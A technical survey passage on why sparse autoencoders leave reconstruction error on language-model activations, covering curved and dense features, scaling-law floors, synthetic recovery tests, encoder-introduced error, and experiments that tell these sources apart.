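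A single curved feature can keep a dictionary from finding rarer features. Michaud and colleagues ran a simulation with α = 0.5 in which the most common feature was a manifold with a small β and all the others were ordinary. A dictionary of 100 million directions found only 3 million features. For β = 0.05, when the manifold already has 97 million directions, one more lowers the loss by 0.05 × (9.7 × 10⁷)^−1.05, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The three-millionth ordinary feature would lower it by (3 × 10⁶)^−1.5, which is also about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Learning a rarer feature would lower the loss less than adding another direction to the manifold.

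Whether real dictionaries behave this way depends on the shape of the manifolds. For points on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05, which is low enough to cause the problem even if α is only 0.07. But when the points also varied in length, from 0.5 to 2, the loss stopped improving after about two directions per dimension. This is probably because a direction with a fixed threshold covers a wider arc when the points are longer. With a threshold of 0.9, it fires on points of length 1 that are within 26° of it, and on points of length 2 that are within 63°. Features in real networks seem to vary in strength, and Michaud and colleagues consider this probably the strongest argument that manifolds do little harm.

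Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling in Gemma Scope dictionaries, where it should produce many pairs of nearly parallel directions. They found only 10 to 100 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbor. In the dictionary they examined more closely, all of those neighbors were dead. They leave open whether tiling occurs in these dictionaries.

The later experiments on Llama partly answer this question. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs and counted how many directions each needed to reconstruct a known manifold. Accuracy leveled off only when the number of directions was well above the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. For the manifold of years, some directions fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others tracked the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from Goodfire, the company behind the study, gives the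 example of temperature, where one direction responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat. So real dictionaries do use more directions on curves than they need. But the harmful case requires the number of directions to keep growing with dictionary width, and the study tried only two widths, 8 and 16 times the dimension of the activations.

Part of a curve can also look like noise when researchers try to simplify it. Olah warns in the same Anthropic update that when a manifold shows up clearly in its few directions of greatest variance, it is tempting to dismiss the rest as noise, even though it may be essential to the manifold's geometry. For example, suppose a network represents the 12 months on a circle of radius 1 and also on a circle of radius 0.3 in two other dimensions, which it goes around five times a year. The second circle holds only 8% of the variance, but it raises the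 squared distance between neighboring months from 0.27 to 0.60. Without it, March and April would be much harder for a later layer to distinguish.

### Dense components

Some information is present on nearly every token. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the two most active directions, which fired on about 40% and 35% of tokens, tracked how late or early a token came in the text. They suspect that TopK cut off these directions' weaker activations, which would leave a small part of a simple feature in the residual. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that such dense directions reflect real computation, such as tracking position or regulating the model's confidence, rather than being artifacts of training, a possibility other researchers had raised.

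An SAE needs only one coefficient per token to represent a single dense direction. A component that varies along hundreds of directions is much harder to represent, because no small set of directions can express it. Increasing k, the number of coefficients kept per token, helps only up to a point. Gao and colleagues found that as k approached the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the SAEs learned many directions that were active most of the time, much like a list of the directions with the most variance. This began around k = 256 and was clear at 512, where the directions were also noticeably harder to interpret.

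### The constant in the scaling law

If a dictionary misses features only because it is too narrow, the error should keep falling as it widens. Gao and colleagues fitted the error of SAEs trained on GPT-4 with a formula that has a shrinking part and a constant part:

L(M, k) = A(k) · M^−s(k) + C(k)

Here L is the FVU. The fitted values are A(k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k), s(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k and C(k) = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k). The table works them out for two values of k:

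| k | Exponent s | Shrinking part at M = 131,072 | Shrinking part at M = 16.8 million | Constant part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

According to the fit, two thirds of the error with 16.8 million directions and k = 32 would remain however much the width increased.

The constant surprised Gao and colleagues, because an arbitrarily wide SAE can reconstruct anything, but the formula fitted much worse without it. They don't claim to fully understand it, but they hypothesize that activations are a mixture of components with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured might be pure Gaussian noise. To see how SAEs handle such noise, they trained SAEs with k = 32 on random Gaussian vectors with 768 entries, the same number as activations from GPT-2 small. The error scaled as the width to the power −0.04, compared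 with about −0.26 for the real activations. At these rates, halving the error takes a dictionary about 34 million times as wide for the noise, but only 14 times as wide for the real activations.

Noise is hard for an SAE to reconstruct because even a perfect encoder would gain little from a wider dictionary. If data are spread evenly over all directions in n dimensions, the chance that a given set of k directions can rebuild an activation with a relative squared error of at most ε is roughly proportional to ε^((n−k)/2). A dictionary of width M contains at most M^k such sets, so the error can't fall faster than about M^(−2k/(n−k)). For n = 768 and k = 32, the exponent is −0.087.

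The Gaussian experiment shows that unstructured noise would produce a nearly flat curve. It doesn't show that GPT-4's activations contain such noise, because structured data can produce the same kind of curve. Rare features with α = 0.1 give an exponent of −0.1, and the pseudorandom signs r(t) from the earlier example would also give a nearly flat curve.

Curvature is another possible cause. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026, *The Geometric Wall*) trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on 150 synthetic manifolds in 128 dimensions, independently varying each manifold's curvature and number of dimensions. The SAEs reconstructed the flat manifolds almost perfectly, so there was no appreciable noise to explain the error on the others. Among manifolds with at least seven dimensions, the rate at which error fell with SAE width depended mainly on the number of dimensions, which explained 82% of its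 variation, against 9% for curvature. Curvature better predicted the error left at the largest width, explaining 51% of its variation, against 23% for the number of dimensions. This error remains because k directions span a flat region, and a curved surface bends away from it.

The evidence from real activations is more limited. Zaher and colleagues fitted the scaling law to all 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries for the activations between layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Only six layers had the three or more widths needed to estimate a constant. Within each model, the layers with higher curvature and more dimensions had higher constants, as expected, but six layers are too few to confirm the pattern. They also decline to treat the error of the widest dictionaries as the limit at infinite width.

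That limit is known to be zero. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary can reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single coefficient, because it can have a direction pointing at every possible activation. Such a dictionary would be useless for understanding the network and far too large to train. By the calculation above, reaching an FVU of 0.1 with one coefficient on evenly spread data in 768 dimensions would take more than 10³⁸⁰ directions. So C(k) can be an excellent summary of the results at widths people can train and still be wrong about the error that remains in the limit. Over a limited range of widths, a constant is hard to distinguish from a term that shrinks very slowly.

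The constant also depends on the method. The fitted value falls from 0.20 to 0.18 when k rises from 32 to 128, for the same activations. It describes TopK SAEs trained with one recipe, and a method that could represent curves directly might leave a smaller remainder. Insufficient training could also raise the constant, since wide dictionaries need more data, and Gao and colleagues lacked the computing budget to train their 16-million-direction SAE to convergence. Part of the remainder may come from errors on features the dictionary already contains, and Engels and colleagues tried to separate these errors from the rest.

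### Recovery when the features are known

Researchers can directly check which features an SAE missed only when the data is synthetic, because nobody has a full list of a language model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as features and built each activation from about 20 of them. It then trained SAEs of four designs, each with exactly 3,200 learned directions and a target of 20 active ones to match the data. A feature's recovery score is its highest cosine similarity with any learned direction.

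| Design | Features recovered, all equally common | Features recovered, frequencies varying widely |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

The three weaker designs still explained about 67% of the variance when all features were equally common. In that test, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any direction of the BatchTopK SAE. When feature frequencies varied from about 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 16, all four designs explained about 71%, and almost all the features they found were among the most common. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit of 20 coefficients for every activation, which leaves less room for alternative solutions than the other designs, where the number can vary.

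The test is hard because the k log(D/k) rule from the section on interference gives about 101 dimensions here, before any constant factor, and the data had only 100. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so the low recovery rates may not apply to them. The scoring is lenient in that a single learned direction can count as the match for two true features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark on synthetic data, pairs directions and features one to one and reports recovery separately from explained variance.

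The warning about explained variance seems to apply to real models. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B, requiring each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. These SAEs explained only about 6% less variance than unrestricted ones.

An SAE can miss over 90% of the features and still reconstruct fairly well because some features in the synthetic data are much more common than others. The most common 7% to 9% of features account for 50% to 59% of all feature activity. The weaker designs could get most of their 71% from those features and the rest from directions that blend several other features.

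For TopK, the same calculation points to a different source of error. If the 43% of features it recovered were the most common ones, they account for almost 99% of the activity, yet the SAE left 29% of the variance unexplained. Missing features can then explain only a small part of that residual, so most of it must come from errors in the directions or coefficients of the features the SAE did find.

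## Error that the method itself adds

An SAE can learn a feature and still reconstruct it badly, as the synthetic test with TopK suggests. Errors in reconstructing learned features are called introduced error. They appear in the residual, although nothing in the network corresponds to them.

### Wrong coefficients and wrong directions

Many early SAEs made their coefficients too small because their training loss penalized the sum of the coefficients (an L1 penalty) instead of the number of nonzero ones. Suppose a feature has strength a, and the dictionary contains its exact direction, perpendicular to all the others. The loss (a − z)² + λz is then lowest at the coefficient z = a − λ/2. With a = 3 and λ = 0.5, the coefficient is 2.75, and a piece of length 0.25 stays in the residual. A feature weaker than λ/2 gets a coefficient of zero, so all of it stays in the residual. *Do Sparse Autoencoders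 Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves this for dictionaries of perpendicular directions.

*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) introduces an SAE designed to avoid the biases of the L1 penalty. Newer designs shrink reconstructions less, but Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations.

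An encoder can also give wrong coefficients because it is too simple for the task. If the three directions lie at 120° to each other in a plane and at most two features are active at once, every point in the plane has exactly one correct description. Feature 3 should be zero when x lies in the 120° wedge between w₁ and w₂, and positive in the other 240°. An SAE with a ReLU computes each coefficient from one weighted sum of x and a threshold, so the coefficient is positive on one side of a straight line, and that region cannot match a 240° wedge. A TopK encoder can pick the right pair of directions here, but it still gets coefficients wrong, because the correct formula for feature 1 depends on whether feature 2 or feature 3 is also active.

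O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that when features outnumber dimensions and at least two can be active at once, a standard sparse autoencoder's encoder can't always find the best sparse description, even if a slower search could recover every feature's strength exactly. This shortfall is called the amortization gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough. In experiments on synthetic data, O'Neill and colleagues recovered the true strengths more accurately by using more expressive encoders, with little extra computation.

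Dead directions contribute nothing to any reconstruction, so they make a dictionary effectively narrower than its nominal width, as in the largest one that Templeton and colleagues trained. A researcher who compares dictionaries by nominal width could blame a loss on the rarity of features when it partly comes from training.

A dictionary can also learn a direction that mixes two features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies this in an SAE with room for a single direction. In one case, the data contain two perpendicular features of strength 1. The first occurs alone in 30% of inputs, both occur together in 10%, and the rest contain neither. If the SAE learns the first feature exactly, its average squared error is 0.1, all from the missing second feature. Tilting its direction about 17° toward the second feature reduces the error to 0.07. The table shows what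 the tilted direction does, with the two features as axes.

| Features present | Activation | Reconstruction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | (0.92, 0.28) | (0.08, −0.28) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (1.19, 0.36) | (−0.19, 0.64) |

In the first row, the residual points away from the second feature, even though the input doesn't contain that feature. The exact direction would have left no residual in this row. Training produces the tilt because the tilt reduces the larger error in the second row.

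Chanin and colleagues call this hedging, and its effect depends on how the features are related. When the features were independent, the SAE learned the first correctly, although its constant vector absorbed part of the second. When the features tended not to occur together, the direction it learned for the first included a negative component of the second. When the dictionary had room for both features and they were merely correlated, the SAE learned both correctly.

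To look for hedging in a real model, they trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, then added 64 directions to each and continued training. If an old direction contains part of a feature that a new direction now represents, the old one should lose that part. They subtracted the change expected by chance and compared each SAE with a copy trained for just as long without the new directions. Hedging was strongest in dictionaries of 4,096 directions or fewer but still occurred at 65,536, the largest size they tried.

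Calling a merged direction an error assumes that the network represents the two features separately. Shi and colleagues point out that a network may itself merge correlated features, in which case a dictionary that also merges them describes the network correctly.

Some flaws in a dictionary leave no residual. In Gemma 2 2B, one direction responds to words that begin with S but does not respond to "short", because a direction for that word carries the information instead. Researchers call this absorption. Shi and colleagues construct a case where absorption goes from none to complete while the reconstruction stays perfect, so a small residual does not guarantee that a dictionary has the right features.

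### Three parts of a residual

Engels and colleagues combine these possibilities in one model. They assume that an activation is a sum of features plus a dense component, Dense(x), and that an SAE of width M learns the M most common features imperfectly. If f_i and w_i are the true strength and direction of feature i, and f̂_i and ŵ_i are the SAE's versions, the residual is

e(x) = Σ_{i>M} f_i w_i + Dense(x) + Σ_{i≤M} (f_i w_i − f̂_i ŵ_i)

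The first sum contains the unlearned features, and the last term is the introduced error. Dense(x) can be anything that no small set of directions can express, such as random noise or features with no fixed direction, and the model does not distinguish between these possibilities.

The assumption that an SAE leaves most of Dense(x) in the residual is reasonable if Dense(x) spreads over many dimensions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* proves that TopK, with perpendicular directions and K coefficients, captures at most about K log k / k of variance spread evenly over k dimensions. For K = 60 and k = 3,584, this limit is about 14%.

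The first sum is complicated because a feature can stay unlearned for reasons other than rarity. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions under which even the dictionary that minimizes the training loss leaves a feature in its residual. A stronger sparsity penalty makes these conditions easier to meet.

The three parts can also cancel each other. In the second row of the table above, the unlearned feature contributes (0, 1) to the residual and the introduced error contributes (−0.19, −0.36). Their squared lengths are 1 and 0.17, but the squared length of their sum is only 0.45. The SAE introduces this error because it offsets some of the unlearned feature. A statement such as "15% of the variance is introduced error" therefore also requires the parts to be roughly uncorrelated.

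### Predicting the residual from the activation

Nobody can compute the three parts for a real model, since the true features are unknown. Engels and colleagues measured how much of the residual a linear regression can predict from x. Their main experiments used Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and they ran further tests on other layers and on Gemma 2 2B. For layer 20, they ran the model on 300 texts from the Pile, a large public collection, and kept about 247,000 activations of 3,584 entries each. They fitted the regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest, using R², the share of variance that the prediction explains.

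Their regressions predicted the squared length of the residual with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95. Except in the first few layers, they did better than predictions from the token, the number of active coefficients, the model's loss or the length of x. The squared length of a residual made of rare features would be predictable in this way. Suppose two perpendicular features, with unit directions w₁ and w₂, have strengths 2 and 3 whenever they are present. The dot product of x with 2w₁ + 3w₂ is 4 if only the first is present, 9 if only the second is, and 13 if both are, which equals the squared length of x in each case.

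A residual can contain a lot of noise and still have a predictable length, because R² measures only how well a regression predicts variation in length, and random vectors with thousands of entries all have nearly the same length. Suppose the features in a residual have a combined squared length that averages 20, with a standard deviation of 10, and a regression predicts this squared length perfectly. Adding independent Gaussian noise with an average squared length of 40 makes the residual two thirds noise, but lowers the best possible R² only to about 0.98.

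Predicting the residual vector itself is harder. Engels and colleagues fitted a matrix B and a constant vector c to bring Bx + c as close as possible to e(x). The R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 and fell as dictionaries became wider or used more coefficients. The prediction captured more than shrinkage. If every reconstruction were exactly 0.9x, the residual would be 0.1x, and the prediction would point the same way as x. The actual cosine similarity between the prediction and x was about 0.5.

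These R² values are averages over the 3,584 coordinates, and Shi and colleagues warn against reading them as shares of the total variance. Suppose a residual has two coordinates, one with variance 9 and R² 0.9, the other with variance 1 and R² 0.1. The average R² is 0.5, but the prediction explains 82% of the total variance. If the two R² values are swapped, the average is still 0.5, but the prediction explains 18% of the total variance. So when Engels and colleagues say that about half of the error vector is predictable, they are describing the average coordinate.

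They call the predictable part of the residual linear error and the rest nonlinear error. At layer 20, among dictionaries with about the same number of active coefficients, linear error shrank as the dictionaries became wider, while nonlinear error stayed at a roughly constant share of the activation's variance. The same was true of individual tokens. Nonlinear error fell when the SAE could use more coefficients. At several other layers it also fell somewhat with width, though there were few dictionaries to compare.

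The constancy of the nonlinear error suggests that it accounts for most of the floor in the scaling law. For layer 20, the fitted FVU is 0.186 + 2.708 × M^−0.317, which gives 0.31 at M = 16,384 directions. The two kinds of error were about equal in a dictionary of that size, so each would be roughly 0.155. If the nonlinear error stays there as the width grows without limit and the total approaches 0.186, the linear error would fall to about 0.03.

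Engels and colleagues argue that the method introduces most of the nonlinear error, and that linear error consists mostly of unlearned features and the dense component. If so, the method causes about five sixths of the floor. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates a fit and relies on averaged R² values. The interpretation also depends on whether linear and nonlinear error differ in kind.

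### Do the two parts differ?

If nonlinear error contains few real features, a new SAE trained on it should do badly. Engels and colleagues took an SAE with about 16,000 directions and trained one new SAE on its linear error and another on its nonlinear error. The SAE trained on linear error left 54% of that error's variance unexplained, and the one trained on nonlinear error left 59%. The directions learned from linear error were also about five percentage points more interpretable, measured by how well a language model could use a written description of a direction to predict when it fires.

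Both differences go in the expected direction, but they are small. A new dictionary could still explain 41% of the part that supposedly contains few features, compared with 46% of the part that supposedly contains many. This might be partly because introduced error has a sparse structure of its own. In the hedging example, the residual points the same way every time the first feature occurs alone, so a second dictionary could learn that direction as if it were a feature.

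Replacing x with the reconstruction raises the model's loss. Engels and colleagues also measured how much of this increase disappeared when they added back only one kind of error. Each kind reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size, though linear error may have reduced it slightly more for its size. Nonlinear error therefore matters to the output, even if the SAE created it. Adding back error that the SAE introduced can lower the loss even if that error carries no information of its own, because doing so corrects a mistake in the reconstruction.

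A discussion under the forum post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* raises the same issue. In the post's experiments on how Gemma 2 2B chooses between singular and plural verbs, restoring the residual helped the model compute the features it needs. One reader suggested that if only nonlinear error has this effect, the reason might simply be that it keeps the activation within the range the later layers normally receive. One of the post's authors replied that swapping in the residual from a sentence with the other verb form pushed the model toward that form, as if the residual contained information about the sentence. Neither had tested the two kinds of error separately.

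If nonlinear error comes from the encoder, a better encoder should reduce it. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a search procedure that chooses coefficients separately for each activation. The search used as many coefficients as the original encoder. Total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. They suspect that the search mostly corrected easy errors such as shrinkage, which are linear.

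This result is some evidence against equating nonlinear error with introduced error, since better coefficients should reduce introduced error first. The remaining mistakes may still be in the dictionary's directions, which the search could not change. The search is also greedy, so it may miss the best coefficients.

The outputs of SAEs on the preceding layer and its components predicted only 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error. The SAE's own reconstruction predicted 50% of it, but Engels and colleagues caution that nonlinear error is by definition partly a function of the reconstruction.

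A different experiment supports the link between linear error and unlearned features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text only and compared them with the general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries. The specialized SAEs left a smaller residual, and linear regression predicted less of it. One would expect both results if the specialized SAEs learned features that the general-purpose ones had left in their linear error.

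### What linear predictability can separate

Engels and colleagues checked their method on data where they knew the answer. They treated the reconstructions from a Gemma Scope SAE as activations, so the true features were the SAE's own directions. They left out some directions to imitate unlearned features, added Gaussian noise to the activations to imitate a dense component, and added Gaussian noise to the reconstructions to imitate introduced error. They then estimated both kinds of noise by regression and compared the estimates with the noise they had added.

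| Noise added to | Correlation with estimated dense component | Correlation with estimated introduced error |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Reconstructions | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The method told the two apart well. But the imitation introduced error was random and independent of x, so no regression on x could have predicted it. The check therefore shows only that the method works when introduced error is unpredictable in this way, and much real introduced error may be predictable from x. In the hedging example, the single direction is active on every input that contains a feature, so the reconstruction and the residual are each a fixed matrix times x. A regression would predict the residual perfectly and count all of it as linear error, including the introduced part. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their method underestimates introduced error and overestimates the dense component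 if a linear function of x can approximate introduced error.

A second check failed. The activations were sums of about 100 features out of 100,000 with random directions in 4,000 dimensions, and the simulated SAE reconstructed some features perfectly and omitted the rest. Because there was no noise, the nonlinear error should have been zero, but the unexplained variance formed a curve that was highest when the SAE had learned an intermediate number of features.

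Interference between features doesn't change the activation x, but it can make ordinary unlearned features look like nonlinear error. Suppose the omitted features account for a share p of the variance, and both they and the learned features spread evenly over all dimensions. The best linear prediction of the omitted part is then p · x, which also contains p times the learned part. This leaves an error equal to p(1 − p) of the activation's variance, which is largest, at a quarter, when p is one half. With many overlapping directions, no matrix can pick out the omitted features without also picking up learned ones.

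Engels and colleagues attribute the failure to random vectors being a poor model of activations, and cite other work that found the same. That may be right, but the directions in their successful check are also biased, because an SAE had already learned them. Nobody knows which set is more like the features that SAEs miss. The two problems also affect the estimate in opposite ways. Overlap makes unlearned features count as introduced error, while shrinkage and hedging make introduced error count as something else. The size of the nonlinear part is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on introduced error.

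Linear predictability is even less informative about whether a residual contains structure or noise. In terms of usable information, the regression measures how much of e(x) can be predicted linearly from x, which already contains the unlearned features and the dense component. Suppose the SAE in the invented network reconstructs g(t) perfectly, so that the introduced error is zero and the residual is just the pseudorandom signs r(t). If g(t) varies only within 1,000 of the 4,000 dimensions, a matrix can read r(t) directly from the other 3,000, and the regression explains about 76% of it. If g(t) has the same total variance spread evenly over all 4,000, the regression explains only 20%.

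By the criterion of Engels and colleagues, 24% of the residual would be nonlinear error in the first case and 80% in the second. The score changes because it depends on how much of the residual has its own subspace, even though the signs are equally meaningless in both cases to anyone without the key.

Being able to predict the dense component linearly is also no reason to treat it as noise. Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a separate dense channel for parts of the activation that resist sparse description. Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, build such a channel by adding a small linear map beside the SAE. They hypothesize that the dense component is important to the model's computation, as *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* argues for single dense directions. But a linear map would copy the dense component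 into that channel equally well if the component were random, so copying it does not show that it is important.

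## Which observations would tell the readings apart

Predicting the residual from the activation separates the four readings poorly. Other tests change the method, the network or the activation and record what happens to the residual:

- Train an SAE with a wider dictionary and check whether the residual shrinks.
- Keep the dictionary, but choose the coefficients with a better encoder.
- Retrain the SAE with a new seed and compare the two residuals on the same inputs.
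- Retrain the network with a new seed, train an SAE on it, and compare again.
- Add the residual of another input to the reconstruction and measure how much the network's output changes.

The table shows what each reading predicts. "Interference" here means false firings that an earlier layer has written into the activation, since other interference does not change the activation. The last column assumes that the network uses the features that the SAE missed or got wrong.

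| Reading | Wider dictionary | Better encoder | New SAE seed | New network seed | Residual of another input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | little change | little change | same residual | different, unless the data fix how features overlap | output changes little |
| Unused structure | shrinks only if sparse | little change | same residual | returns if it comes from the input, not if it comes from the starting weights | output stays the same |
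| Missed: rare features | shrinks | little change | same residual | returns | output changes |
| Missed: curved or dense structure | shrinks slowly or not at all | little change | same residual | returns | output changes |
| Introduced error | little change, unless the new SAE makes fewer mistakes | shrinks if the coefficients were wrong, not if the directions were | different residual | different | output changes |

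### What each test cannot separate

A residual that shrinks when the dictionary widens could be rare features that the network uses or sparse structure that it ignores, because SAE training rewards capturing both equally. A residual that does not shrink could be interference, dense structure or error introduced by the SAE. More relevant training data can substitute for more width. The clinical SAEs of *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained on 195,000 questions and answers, explained up to 20% more variance than general-purpose ones, but that doesn't show that the network uses the additional structure they captured.

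The size of the residual can also be misleading. In some models, a single direction holds nearly all the variance and an SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly. If its share of the variance is w₁, the FVU of everything else is about 1/(1 − w₁) times the reported FVU. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a factor of about 890 in Qwen-2.5-7B, which implies a w₁ of 99.89%. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the remaining "content" variance unexplained. A wider dictionary could therefore explain much more of the content variance while barely changing the reported FVU.

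A better encoder cannot tell apart interference, unused structure and missed features, since none of them is in the dictionary. It works well when the original encoder's mistake is simple. In his toy network, Bal kept an SAE's active directions and refitted only their coefficients. For an SAE with an L1 penalty, this raised the coefficients by 22.5% and closed 91% of the reconstruction gap, while a TopK SAE's coefficients hardly moved. The search that Engels and colleagues tried on a real model helped only a little.

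A better encoder can also shrink the residual when the dictionary lacks the network's feature. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the feature is (0.6, 0.8). An encoder that can use both directions reconstructs the feature exactly, with coefficients 0.6 and 0.8, so the residual falls to zero. Shi and colleagues describe this in a synthetic benchmark, where greedy search encoders used the overlap between true directions to reconstruct well without recovering those directions.

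Retraining the SAE separates introduced error from the other readings only if one compares the residual vectors and not just their sizes. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), the mean squared error over three SAE seeds was 1.1601 ± 0.0022, a variation of 0.2%, which could come from three identical residuals or three quite different ones. A residual that changes between seeds is not necessarily introduced error, because two dictionaries may include different rare features. Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs tend to share fewer features across seeds, so the test gets harder to interpret at the widths where rare features appear.

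Comparing regions of activation space instead of single directions may help. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize one SAE's unstable directions and found that it worked about as well on an SAE trained with another seed. If residuals from different seeds lie in the same region but differ within it, the region is probably a property of the network's activations, and the differences may come from the method.

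Retraining the network from a new seed cannot tell apart interference, introduced error and leftovers of the starting weights, because all three may change. Nor can it distinguish missed features from unused structure that comes from the input. In the toy comparison by Olah and colleagues, the useful weights agreed across two seeds and the interference weights did not, but those networks had known features that could be matched. Comparing residuals across networks requires a measure that does not depend on each network's axes, such as whether the same pairs of texts have similar residuals. The new network also needs a new SAE, so a difference in the residuals could come from the network or the SAE.

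Some quantities stay stable across retraining. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied small networks trained to solve physics equations. SAEs with different seeds found different directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.35 after matching, but a measure of how the causal effect was localized remained stable when the networks themselves were retrained with new seeds.

Swapping the residual shows whether the network uses the structure in it, but not whether that structure comes from features the SAE missed or error the SAE introduced. The residual also corrects the SAE's mistakes, so removing that correction changes the output too.

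### Three residuals of equal variance

An invented example shows how the tests work together. Activations at one layer have 8,000 entries, and later layers read only the first 4,000. Those 4,000 entries contain 100,000 common features with random directions, each with strength 2 when active. An SAE has learned all 100,000 directions exactly. Its loss is the squared error plus 1 for every nonzero coefficient, so using a direction lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 1.

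Three versions of this network differ in what the SAE leaves out:

- **Rare features.** Each token activates 40 common features and, on average, ten out of a million rare ones. Each rare feature has strength 2 and occurs in one token in 100,000. Later layers use these features, but the dictionary has none of them.
- **Pseudorandom signs.** Each token activates 40 common features, and the second half of the activation holds the 4,000 signs r(t), each ±0.1. Nothing reads them.
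- **Encoder mistakes.** Each token activates 50 common features, but for a random fifth of its directions the SAE has set the threshold so high that they never fire. On average it misses ten active features per token.

An active feature adds 4 to the squared length. The residual's average squared length is 10 × 4 = 40 in the first and third versions and 4,000 × 0.01 = 40 in the second. The activation's variance is about 200 in all three versions, so all three SAEs have an FVU of 0.2.

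| Test | Rare features | Pseudorandom signs | Encoder mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared length with 600,000 directions | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Squared length after an exact search for coefficients | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity of residuals from two SAE seeds | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Pairs of tokens with similar residuals that recur in a new network | all | none beyond chance | about a fifth |
| Output after a swap | changes | stays the same | changes |

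The wider dictionary has room for half of the million rare features, and each one it adds lowers the squared error by 4 and raises the sparsity penalty by 1. It doesn't reduce the error from the signs, because even the best of 500,000 random directions would lower the squared error by only about 0.2, which is less than the penalty. The error from encoder mistakes also stays the same if the new SAE again sets a fifth of its thresholds too high.

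With a new seed, the SAE silences a different fifth of its directions. On average, the old and new residuals then share two of their ten missing features, which gives a cosine similarity of (2 × 4)/40 = 0.2. In the other two versions, the SAE leaves out the same vector with every seed.

The test on the new network compares the residuals of pairs of tokens. Two tokens that share a rare feature have residuals with a dot product of about 4, while unrelated pairs typically have one within about 0.6 of zero. If the new network learns the same rare features, the same pairs will have large dot products. If the residuals instead come from signs set by a key, the new network would have a different key or no such component, so its signs would produce no matching pairs.

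Only the network test gives a different result for each of the three readings, and for a large model it requires a full training run. The wider dictionary and the exact search together separate the readings just as well with much less compute. But the result expected under each reading depends on the details. If later layers ignored the rare features, a swap would leave the output unchanged, as it does for the signs. If a later layer decoded a message from the signs, a swap would change the output, as it does for rare features. The wider dictionary and the exact search test whether a method can find the missing part, while the swap tests whether the network uses it.

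### Does a residual hurt more than random noise?

Most tests on real residuals have been of the last kind, with various replacements. In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced activations of GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions. This changed the next-token probabilities about 2 to 4.5 times as much as moving the activation the same distance in a random direction, and Gurnee called the errors pathological. The finding seemed to rule out shapeless noise, since removing such a residual should change the predictions about as much as any random change of the same length.

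A random direction is a weak baseline, though. Suppose the output depends only on one direction u, which holds 10% of the activations' variance. A random perturbation of length 10 in 768 dimensions has an average squared component of 100/768 = 0.13 along u. For a perturbation of the same length that varies the way real activations do, the average is 10. For small changes the KL divergence grows with the square of the component, so the second perturbation produces about 77 times as much KL divergence on average. A residual could easily change the output more than a random perturbation does just because it lies in directions where activations normally vary.

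Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, had already tried more realistic perturbations, though not on SAE errors. They compared moving an activation toward another real activation with moving it toward a random vector that had the same mean and covariance as real activations. Moving toward real activations changed the output sooner. This looked like evidence that the network is especially sensitive to its own features.

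The comparison was flawed because moving x a fraction α of the way toward y gives (1 − α)x + αy, which weakens everything already in x, as an arbitrary perturbation does not. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) instead perturbed x along y − z, the difference between two other activations. With that change, real activations and covariance-matched random ones had nearly the same effect. Heimersheim added a note to the earlier report expressing less confidence in its result about sensitive directions.

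Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's experiment on about 2 million tokens. They confirmed that reconstructions do much more damage than random directions, but the damage was generally similar to that of the new baselines. At layer 6, it was nearly identical for SAEs of different sparsity. Results at other layers varied considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain why. Their baseline may be slightly too gentle, since an SAE that shrinks its reconstructions subtracts part of x.

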